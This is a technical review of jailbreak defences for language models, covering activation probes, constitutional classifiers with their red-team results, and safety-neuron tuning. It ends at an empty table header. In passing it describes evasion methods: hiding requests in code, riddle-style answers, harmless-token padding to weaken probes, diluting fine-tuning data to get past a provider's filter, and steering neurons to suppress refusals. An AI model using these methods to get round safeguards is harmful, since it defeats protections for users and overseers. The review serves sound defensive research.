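Probes tend to do well on the types of attack in their training data and much worse on others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts. For each of five open-weight models, they trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether a jailbreak would succeed. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. On familiar attack types, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. When they left one attack type out of training and tested the probes on it, mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and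 many probes did worse than guessing.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features, so there is no single "jailbreak signal" for a probe to find. But their probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, while a detector normally has to recognise harmful content. A probe for dangerous subject matter might transfer better across jailbreaks than one that has learned the features of particular ones.

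Gan and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that accept images. Classifiers that read a single layer were nearly 100% accurate on familiar data, but for every layer the worst result on unfamiliar data was below 80%. Their own detector reads only neurons, drawn from several layers, that seem to cause the harmful answer, since switching them off turns "Sure" into "Sorry". It caught 94% of a new type of attack on LLaVA after training on a varied collection of attacks, but 52% after training on just one type. The variety of the training attacks therefore seems to matter a great deal, even with carefully chosen neurons.

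In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) track how a model's activations change from layer to layer. For each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measure how closely the activation at a new prompt's last token aligns with it. This measure climbs steadily through the layers for harmful prompts but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Their detector, HERALD, reduces the curve to seven numbers, such as its final value and the layer where it first gets high, and feeds them to a very small neural network.

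They compared HERALD with four guard models, identified only as Guard A to Guard D. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful prompts.

| Detector | Average of eight test sets | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD reading OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
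| HERALD reading Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD reading Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD reading Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Guard A | 78.0 | 66.1 |
| Guard B | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Guard C | 84.4 | 96.9 |
| Guard D | 87.8 | 96.4 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats all four guards on WildJailbreak whichever model it reads, but their figures show this only for OLMo2-7B. With the other three models, Guards C and D both score higher than HERALD. Other researchers also can't repeat the comparison without knowing what the guards were.

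Most of HERALD's performance also comes from the end of the curve. The final layer's value alone scored 96.3 on WildJailbreak with OLMo2-7B, about two points below the full method. An attacker can weaken the signal with little effort. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered HERALD's score on another test set from 86.3 to 81.5. Still, HERALD comes close to full guard models despite its small size, which makes probes look attractive as a first check that takes little compute.

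### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its detectors, which it designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detectors mainly target universal jailbreaks, each a single strategy that works for most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions to build such a weapon, so an attack that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

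The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions that cover the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks, including long ones spanning several messages. The researchers then add ordinary harmless text from contractors, not Anthropic's users.

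They used these data to fine-tune two classifiers, one for prompts and a streaming one for answers. When the rules change, the developers can edit the list and generate new data. The permitted list was important for limiting false positives because it gives the classifiers examples of harmless text on the same subjects.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

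None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points because they included so much information.

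This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version by fine-tuning a smaller model, expanding the permitted list and resetting the thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, including a limit of 0.5% extra refusals on the longer WildChat conversations.

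The practical version cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, on attacks that used techniques absent from its training data. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is fairly rough because it represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. No paid attackers tried to break this version, so the two headline results, thousands of hours of attacks and 0.38 percentage points of added refusals, come from different systems.

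Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to act as a classifier. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. In a separate test on a sample of the paid attackers' prompts, the safety-trained model alone let through about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

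### The 2026 version

By 2026 attackers had found ways to evade classifiers that checked the prompt and the answer separately. They could scatter a request through a block of computer code so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also have the model answer in riddles or use innocent names for chemicals, so that the answer made no sense without the prompt. Such disguises reduce the quality of the answers by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

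Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all the traffic and pass on only the suspicious part, about 10%. Many false positives are acceptable from this smaller classifier, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

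The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing. By their estimate, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe's training also deals with the problem of shared harmless openings, by giving each token its own weight in the training loss:

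$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

$\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens to keep one odd token from stopping an answer. τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score even if the answer later turns dangerous. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

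The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. On old jailbreaks, this combination beat a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which inflates the results somewhat, though equal weights did nearly as well.

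Paid attackers tested each system with eight target questions. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute is shown relative to the older design, and refusals are shown as a share of real traffic.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Compute | Refusals |
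|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%. It is less clear how much the new design reduces refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different rules and thresholds.

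They also describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the counts are weak evidence for this. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, this would happen about 12% of the time. The payments, the target questions and the protected model also changed between some of the tests. It is safer to conclude that the final system is about as hard to break as the ones that use more compute.

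None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the paid programme found some for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Detectors in commercial use

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the probe-based system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, meaning that it ran alongside the live service so developers could see what it would flag. Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI also checks in two stages. They quote its description of a fast first classifier that determines whether a conversation is about biology. A slower classifier then examines the conversations that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

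OpenAI also screens the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. Yeo and colleagues ran into this filter when they tried to train GPT-4.1-mini to resist jailbreaks, because their training examples contained harmful requests. They got around it by doubling the ratio of harmless to harmful examples, to ten to one. This suggests that a filter on training data can obstruct safety research, and that diluting the data can be enough to evade it.

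In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers use and how they test them.

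## How are safety neurons found and tuned?

In neuron-targeted tuning, developers first look for the neurons that seem most important for handling harmful requests. They then train only those neurons on refusals, hoping to strengthen refusal without disturbing the model's other abilities.

SN-Tune, SafeTuning and NeST choose safety neurons differently. SN-Tune selects neurons whose removal would noticeably change how the model processes every harmful prompt. SafeTuning selects neurons that contribute a lot on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and NeST selects neurons whose activity helps predict whether a prompt is harmful. The three methods could select quite different neurons, even in the same model.

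### SN-Tune: neurons that matter for every harmful prompt

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SN-Tune. Yiran Zhao led this work, while Chongwen Zhao led the work on SafeTuning. The paper defines a neuron broadly as any single row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward blocks.

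To measure how much a neuron *N* in layer *i* matters for a prompt *x*, they compare the layer's output with and without it:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N,\,i}(x) - h_i(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the normal output, $h_{\setminus N,\,i}(x)$ is the output with the neuron's weights set to zero, and the double bars give the length of the difference. A neuron counts as active on a prompt if this length reaches a threshold ε. The safety neurons are those that are active on every prompt in a collection *X* of harmful prompts:

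$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{safe}} = \bigcap_{x \in X} \{\, N : \mathrm{Imp}(N \mid x) \ge \epsilon \,\}$$

Removing neurons one at a time would be extremely slow, so Yiran Zhao and colleagues calculate importance scores for many neurons at once. This is easy in a feed-forward block, where removing a neuron subtracts exactly its activation multiplied by its row of the second matrix. It is harder for the two attention matrices that determine how much each token draws on the others, so there they estimate a neuron's importance from how much removing it changes the attention weights.

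The list of safety neurons shrinks as more prompts are used, because a neuron is excluded if it is inactive on even one prompt. In Llama-3-8B, 10 prompts gave 8,912 safety neurons, 200 gave 2,329 and 800 gave 2,314. Yiran Zhao and colleagues therefore chose to use 200 prompts.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety, however. A neuron that the model needs for any English sentence would be active on every harmful prompt too, and would make the list. The best evidence that the list contains something more specific comes from switching the neurons off:

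| Model | Harmful score, intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Capability, intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

The harmful score is the average attack success rate, in percent, across three sets of harmful requests. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons removed most refusals but lowered capability by at most three points. If the list had consisted mainly of general-purpose neurons, capability should have fallen sharply too.

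In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers increased suddenly once about 0.3% of neurons were switched off. A keyword judge produced the harmful scores, so they are better evidence that refusals disappeared than that detailed harmful answers replaced them. Random neurons are also a rather easy control, because most of them do little on any prompt, whereas the safety neurons were selected for their large effects. A harder test would switch off neurons with equally large effects on harmless prompts.

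### Training on fifty refusals

After identifying the safety neurons, Yiran Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the model on 50 documents in which it refuses harmful questions. They make one pass through the documents with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and set the gradients of all other weights to zero so that only the safety neurons change.

They compared the result with circuit breakers, another training-based defence. The harmful scores below are averages over plain harmful requests and the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks. The last three rows are base models.

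| Model | Before | Circuit breakers | SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B base | 98.8 | 90.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 100.0 | 92.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-7B base | 100.0 | 87.5 | 13.8 |

These are large improvements from very little training, partly because some of the models started out badly. Vicuna complied with 92% of the requests even without a jailbreak. After tuning, PAIR was the most successful attack on Vicuna and Mistral, with success rates of 9% and 8%.

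The three chat models did at least as well on general tests after tuning as before. Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. Training on fifty refusals is very unlikely to have taught it mathematics, so the gain is probably due more to how the test was run, or to chance, than to a change in the model's ability.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) describes a search for feed-forward neurons that behave differently on contrasting prompts. The researchers found such neurons even in base models, which never learned to refuse, with activation differences about as large as in chat models. But adjusting those neurons in a base model mostly changed the content of its answers and had no effect on refusal. The researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism develops during fine-tuning.

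This doesn't contradict the SN-Tune results, since SN-Tune trains the neurons instead of turning them up or down. But it suggests that in a base model the method finds neurons that can be trained to produce refusal, rather than neurons that already produce it. If so, training other neurons might work just as well. Yiran Zhao and colleagues switched off random neurons as a control, but they did not try training an equal number of random neurons on the same 50 documents.

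The method also seems sensitive to its settings. On the Llama-2-7B base model, ten passes through the documents reduced both the harmful score and capability to zero, presumably because the model refused everything. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Capability was only 6.8 after three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but 31.6 after one pass at 10⁻⁶, even though the first setting should change the weights less. Behrouzi and colleagues later got far weaker results from SN-Tune in their own tests, and this sensitivity could be part of the reason.

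Later fine-tuning can also undo the defence. When Yiran Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems, its harmful score on plain requests rose from 0 to 41. When they applied SN-Tune first, the score still reached 38. They suspected that some safety neurons were also "foundation neurons", which the model uses for text in general, so the mathematics training would alter them.

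Yiran Zhao and colleagues found the foundation neurons by running the same detection method on Wikipedia articles. Their variant RSN-Tune trains only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. Its score after mathematics training was 26. On Mistral-7B it was 41, compared with 72 for SN-Tune and 79 with no safety tuning beforehand. So the original set of safety neurons seems to include general-purpose ones, and leaving them out helps. The remaining harm is considerable, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap with the foundation neurons.

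### SafeTuning: subtracting the neurons that harmless prompts use

SafeTuning makes this subtraction part of the basic method. Chongwen Zhao and colleagues consider only feed-forward neurons, and give each one a score:

$$c = a \times \lVert r \rVert$$

*a* is the neuron's activation and *r* is its row of the second feed-forward matrix, so the score measures how much the neuron adds to the token's vector.

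SafeTuning's score for a feed-forward neuron is nearly the same as SN-Tune's, because removing the neuron takes away its contribution to the vector. But SN-Tune ignores the sign of the activation. As written, SafeTuning's formula gives a negative score to a neuron with a negative activation, and so ranks it last even if it changes the vector a lot.

The more important difference is in how the two methods use the scores. In each layer, SafeTuning takes the top *k*% of neurons on harmful prompts, then removes any that are also in the top *k*% on harmless prompts. Suppose a layer has just four neurons, and the method takes the top two:

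| Neuron | Score on harmful prompts | In top two? | Score on harmless prompts | In top two? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3.0 | Yes | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.0 | No | 0.8 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | No | 1.0 | Yes | No |

Only neuron 1 remains. Neuron 2 scores highest on harmful prompts, but it scores just as high on harmless ones, so it probably has a general function.

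The value of *k* can be too small or too large. In this example, taking only the top neuron from each ranking would leave nothing after the subtraction, because neuron 2 leads both. Taking all four would also leave nothing, because the two lists would be identical. On Vicuna, Chongwen Zhao and colleagues found that *k* = 1% was enough to improve safety, even though it left less than 0.1% of neurons to train. Very large values weakened the defence, which they think happens because the two lists overlap more and the subtraction removes more of the safety neurons. They used 3% in their main tests.

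Subtraction may also discard neurons that are important for safety. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of three models before and after safety training. They selected the 20,000 feed-forward neurons whose activations had changed most, about 3% to 6% of the total. Copying only these activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version gave it more than 90% of the trained version's safety, while copying random neurons' activations had no effect.

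When Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead, many of the same neurons changed, but in a different way. They then took the roughly 15,000 neurons that both kinds of training changed and replaced their activations in the safety-trained models with those from the helpfulness-trained models. All three models became more helpful and less safe. If refusal depends on neurons that also have other functions, a method that excludes every shared neuron misses part of the refusal mechanism.

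### Making the model write its own refusals

Chongwen Zhao and colleagues use the selected neurons to produce the training data as well. They add up the neurons' contributions, average them over 100 harmful prompts and over 100 harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, *d*, is a direction that pushes the model towards refusal. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the output *e* of the feed-forward block:

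$$e' = e + \alpha d$$

With α = 3, adding *d* makes the model refuse, and adding its opposite makes the model comply. Judged by keyword matching, steering towards compliance made Llama-2 answer 99% of harmful requests and Vicuna 100%. Steering towards refusal made Llama-2 refuse every harmless request and Vicuna 92%. This is good evidence that activity in these neurons affects refusal rather than just accompanying it.

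The subtraction mattered here too. Without it, steering towards compliance worked only about 20% of the time and damaged the model's understanding. For example, when Chongwen Zhao and colleagues asked for instructions on teaching children to use firearms, the model wrote about the dangers of fire.

To build the training set, they take harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, steer the model into refusing them, and keep 300 pairs of request and refusal. As with SafeDecoding, the refusals are in the model's own words. SafeTuning then adjusts the selected neurons to minimise the loss

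$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(Y_{\text{refuse}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid X_{\text{harm}}, y_{1:t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the refusal. If the model gives each token of a ten-token refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 6.9. Raising each probability to 0.9 reduces it to about 1.1. Training changes only the selected neurons' rows and the weights that determine how active those neurons are.

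This loss includes no harmless examples, so it would not stop the model from learning to refuse everything. SafeTuning relies on the choice of neurons, and on freezing the others, to keep the model useful.

Chongwen Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2 without the subtraction step. Random search attacks then succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the full method, and some answers to harmless questions turned into endlessly repeated formatting markers. They label this version "SN-Tune" in their examples, but it seems to use SafeTuning's own feed-forward neurons, so it is not a fair test of the original SN-Tune. Some of the damage might also come from the amount of training, since too many training passes ruined Yiran Zhao's model.

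### NeST: neurons that help to predict harm

Behrouzi and colleagues object that SN-Tune measures how sensitive a neuron is on harmful prompts without comparing it with harmless ones. NeST starts by making that comparison. It runs both kinds of prompt through the model and records each feed-forward neuron's highest activation on each prompt, because an average over all tokens could hide a strong response to the one or two words that reveal the harm.

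For each layer, NeST then trains a linear probe to predict from these activations whether a prompt is harmful. The probe works like the ones in activation-based detectors, but NeST doesn't use its predictions to block anything. What matters is the weight the probe learns for each neuron, because a large positive weight means that high activity in that neuron is a sign of a harmful prompt. NeST converts the weights in each layer to standard scores:

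$$z_i = \frac{w_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights in that layer. The paper's formula also adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. In the main experiments, a neuron is selected if its weight is positive and its score is above 3. If the weights followed a bell curve, about one neuron in 740 would be selected.

A probe can only find correlations. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that accept images, uses a probe only to list candidate neurons. The researchers then replace each candidate's activation with an average value and compare the resulting drop in refusal probability with the drop for 300 control neurons. NeST does not run such a check on individual neurons before training them.

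The choice of harmless prompts may also be a problem. They come from Natural Reasoning, a collection of challenging reasoning questions, while the harmful prompts are requests for things like bomb-making instructions. A probe could succeed partly by distinguishing exam-style questions from practical requests. Using harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones would make this harder.

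NeST next groups the selected neurons. Two neurons belong together if they tend to be active on the same prompts, and a standard clustering algorithm, *k*-means, finds the groups in each layer. If no division separates the neurons clearly enough, they all go into one group. Each group then gets a single update, which every neuron in it shares:

$$W'_{:,i} = W_{:,i} + U_{:,c(i)}$$

$W_{:,i}$ is the column of weights that feeds neuron *i*, *c(i)* is the neuron's group, and $U_{:,c(i)}$ is that group's update. Training changes only *U*.

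The training set has about 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. The harmful requests are all plain, so the model sees no jailbreaks during training. The training loss directly penalises a model that starts refusing harmless requests, which SafeTuning's loss does not. After five passes through the data, Behrouzi and colleagues add the updates to the original weights, so the model's size and speed don't change.

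There is some evidence that the neuron groups are meaningful. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, training tended to push neurons from the same group in similar directions, while neurons from different groups moved in mostly unrelated directions. However, giving every selected neuron its own update stopped more attacks on average than sharing updates within groups, so sharing is mainly a way to train fewer parameters.

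Selecting more neurons also helped NeST. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 roughly halved the average attack success rate, and raising the threshold to 4 more than tripled the rate. In SafeTuning, by contrast, selecting too many neurons at the start weakens the defence. The methods probably differ because NeST has no subtraction step, so a looser threshold can only add neurons to the list.

### Attention or feed-forward, early or late?

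The researchers disagree about where the safety neurons are. Yiran Zhao and colleagues report that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat are in attention, and that the early layers matter most. They find this plausible because recognising a threat requires understanding the prompt, which they associate with attention, and little factual knowledge, which they associate with the feed-forward blocks. Chongwen Zhao and colleagues instead report safety neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the middle and late layers.

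Different definitions of a safety neuron explain much of the disagreement about attention. SafeTuning, NeST and the method that Chen and colleagues used count only feed-forward neurons, so they could not have found any in attention. Of the four methods, only SN-Tune's could have found that most safety neurons are in attention, so the other three provide no evidence against that.

But the 77% figure depends on the method too. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that SN-Tune's published code keeps a fixed number of neurons from each matrix. For every prompt and layer, it takes the top 1,000 from each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 from each of two feed-forward matrices, so 43% of the candidates at that stage are in attention.

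To reach 77% from there, attention neurons must be about four and a half times as likely as feed-forward neurons to stay on the list for every prompt. If the published figure came from the same code, the fixed numbers affect the percentage but don't fully explain it. Attention neurons might also stay on the list more often because they matter for all prompts, harmful or not. It would be more informative to count the neurons after removing those that also matter for harmless prompts.

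The groups disagree about layers partly because they measured different things. Yiran Zhao and colleagues switched off safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first. Refusal almost disappeared after the first 10 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and after the first 16 in Llama-3-8B. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, the models kept refusing until nearly all the safety neurons were off.

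SafeTuning, by contrast, takes its candidates from the top *k*% of every layer, including the early ones. When Chongwen Zhao and colleagues place safety neurons in the middle and late layers, they mean the layers where they could translate the neurons' activity into relevant words. They did this by multiplying the neurons' combined contribution by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into token scores. From about the tenth layer on, harmful prompts produced words like "Impossible", "Ban" and "Cannot", while harmless ones produced words like "Answer" and "Execute".

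The activations themselves differed between harmful and harmless prompts in every layer. So the early layers may encode that a prompt is harmful in a form that doesn't translate into words, and later layers may turn this into a refusal. Yiran Zhao and colleagues found ten early layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat to be critical, and these end roughly where Chongwen Zhao's readable words begin, which fits this account quite well. The account doesn't explain why switching off the late safety neurons had so little effect, unless other late neurons can take over.

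The readable words are weaker evidence than they may seem. Chen and colleagues translated individual safety neurons in the same way and got conjunctions, closing brackets and words related to food, but nothing about safety. Both results could be right, because Chongwen Zhao and colleagues translated the sum of many neurons, which could together produce "Cannot" even if no single neuron has that meaning.

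Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeuroBreak* that selecting neurons by a cut-off score can't explain why a neuron matters or how its role varies between situations. Like Yiran Zhao and colleagues, they count a row of any weight matrix as a neuron, but they concentrate on "dedicated safety neurons", which have little other function. Their software lets an expert compare what those neurons do under different attacks, then switch them off or retrain them to test a hypothesis.

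### Do different prompts lead to the same neurons?

If refusal depends on a fixed set of neurons, detection should find roughly the same neurons from different collections of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues tested this by running SN-Tune's detection method on ten collections of 200 harmful prompts each, which produced ten lists of neurons. They divided the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 1.

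| Model | Overlap of the ten lists | After removing neurons that harmless prompts use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. NeST looks much more stable by comparison. When Behrouzi and colleagues switched to a different collection of harmful prompts, the overlap averaged 90%. (It was 77% when they changed only the random seed used to train the probe, which they put down to neurons close to the threshold.)

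However, ten lists are much less likely to agree than two. Suppose there is a fixed set of safety neurons, and each list independently includes 95% of them and nothing else. Any two lists would overlap by about 0.90, but all ten would overlap by only about 0.60. The first column of the table is therefore compatible with NeST's 90%. By the same calculation, an overlap of 0.16 among ten lists corresponds to about 0.71 between two, which is clearly worse but still substantial.

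The kind of prompt also affects which neurons are found. Nine of the ten collections came from the same source, and adding the last of these nine hardly changed the overlap on Llama-3-8B. Adding the tenth, SN-Tune's original collection, cut the remaining overlap by almost a quarter. Yiran Zhao's finding that the number of neurons levels off at 200 prompts doesn't rule this out, because a list can stop shrinking with prompts from one source and still differ from the list another source would give.

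A defence could still work with an unstable list of neurons, because several groups of neurons may be able to produce a refusal and training any of them could be enough. Li and colleagues stress that they are questioning the methods' consistency, not their effectiveness. But the instability is greatest after removing the neurons used for harmless prompts, and SafeTuning removes such neurons before training. Li and colleagues did not test SafeTuning, so it is unclear whether repeating its selection with new prompts would identify the same neurons.

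## What do direct comparisons show?

Training safety neurons could still be the best defence even if each search finds a somewhat different set of them. To find out, researchers need to run several defences on the same model against the same attacks. Chongwen Zhao and colleagues did this for SafeTuning, which stopped more jailbreaks than SafeDecoding or a perplexity filter. However, they did not test a guard model, and figures for the same defence differ a lot between papers.

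### SafeTuning against four other defences

Besides SafeDecoding and a perplexity filter, Zhao and colleagues tested two defences that only change the prompt. Self-Reminder adds instructions to answer responsibly, and ICD (in-context defence) adds an example of a harmful request followed by a refusal.

All the experiments used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each attack had one prompt per request, so one percentage point in its success rate is one prompt. Responses were checked against a list of refusal phrases to determine whether an attack had succeeded, and a language model rated harm from 1 to 5.

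To measure usefulness, they took 200 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. A language model compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model won, with ties counting as half. The results for Vicuna were:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | AIM | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
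| None | 33% | 66% | 95% | 68% | 61.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 53% | 70% | 59% | 41.0% |
| ICD | 15% | 37% | 92% | 57% | 47.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 17% | 47% | 93% | 68% | 47.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 2% | 16% | 40% | 1% | 44.3% |
| SafeTuning | 0% | 5% | 13% | 0% | 54.1% |

Random search was the hardest attack to stop, and SafeTuning's lead was clearest against it. The harm score was also lowest with SafeTuning, at 1.46, compared with 2.38 with SafeDecoding and 4.64 with no defence. With 100 prompts, a gap as large as the one between 40% and 13% would very rarely arise by chance.

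SafeTuning also kept more of Vicuna's usefulness than the other defences did, although the model's win rate still fell by about 7 points. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance.

On Llama-2, PAIR and AIM almost never worked even without a defence. That leaves two informative attacks:

| Defence | GCG | Random search | Win rate |
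|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 69% | 58.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 69% | 25.9% |
| ICD | 2% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 4% | 2% | 15.6% |
| SafeDecoding | 2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SafeTuning | 1% | 1% | 60.0% |

SafeTuning did best overall, but Zhao and colleagues' claim in their abstract that it "outperforms all four baseline defenses" isn't quite true on Llama-2. There, the perplexity filter did better against GCG and ICD did better against random search, each by a single prompt. Both have much bigger faults, though, as the filter did nothing against random search and ICD made the model far less useful.

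Llama-2 is a poor model for ranking defences because it is already hard to jailbreak without them. Of the eight models compared in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted best, giving safe answers to 86.5% of jailbreak prompts. In Zhao's test, four of the five defences cut the success rate of random search to 3% or less, so only their win rates clearly differ.

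The refusal list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer that opens with a warning may count as a refusal. SafeTuning still has the best or joint-best harm score on Vicuna for every attack, so any miscounting probably doesn't change the ranking.

More importantly, SafeTuning was trained on 300 refusals and SafeDecoding on at most 72. Zhao and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning, such as LoRA, on the same 300 refusals. Their results are good evidence that SafeTuning works, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from selecting neurons and how much from the extra refusals.

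### SafeDecoding against six other defences

Xu and colleagues had already compared SafeDecoding with six defences on the same two models. Three were the perplexity filter, ICD and Self-Reminder. The others were self-examination, in which the model checks its finished answer; paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5 rewords the prompt; and retokenization, which splits words into smaller tokens to break up attack strings.

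For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they took 50 requests from AdvBench and made new attack prompts for each model. They also used three sets of ready-made jailbreaks, including DeepInception. They judged success and harm in much the same way as Zhao and colleagues, and measured usefulness on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The attack success rates below are for Vicuna:

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Llama-2 |
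|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
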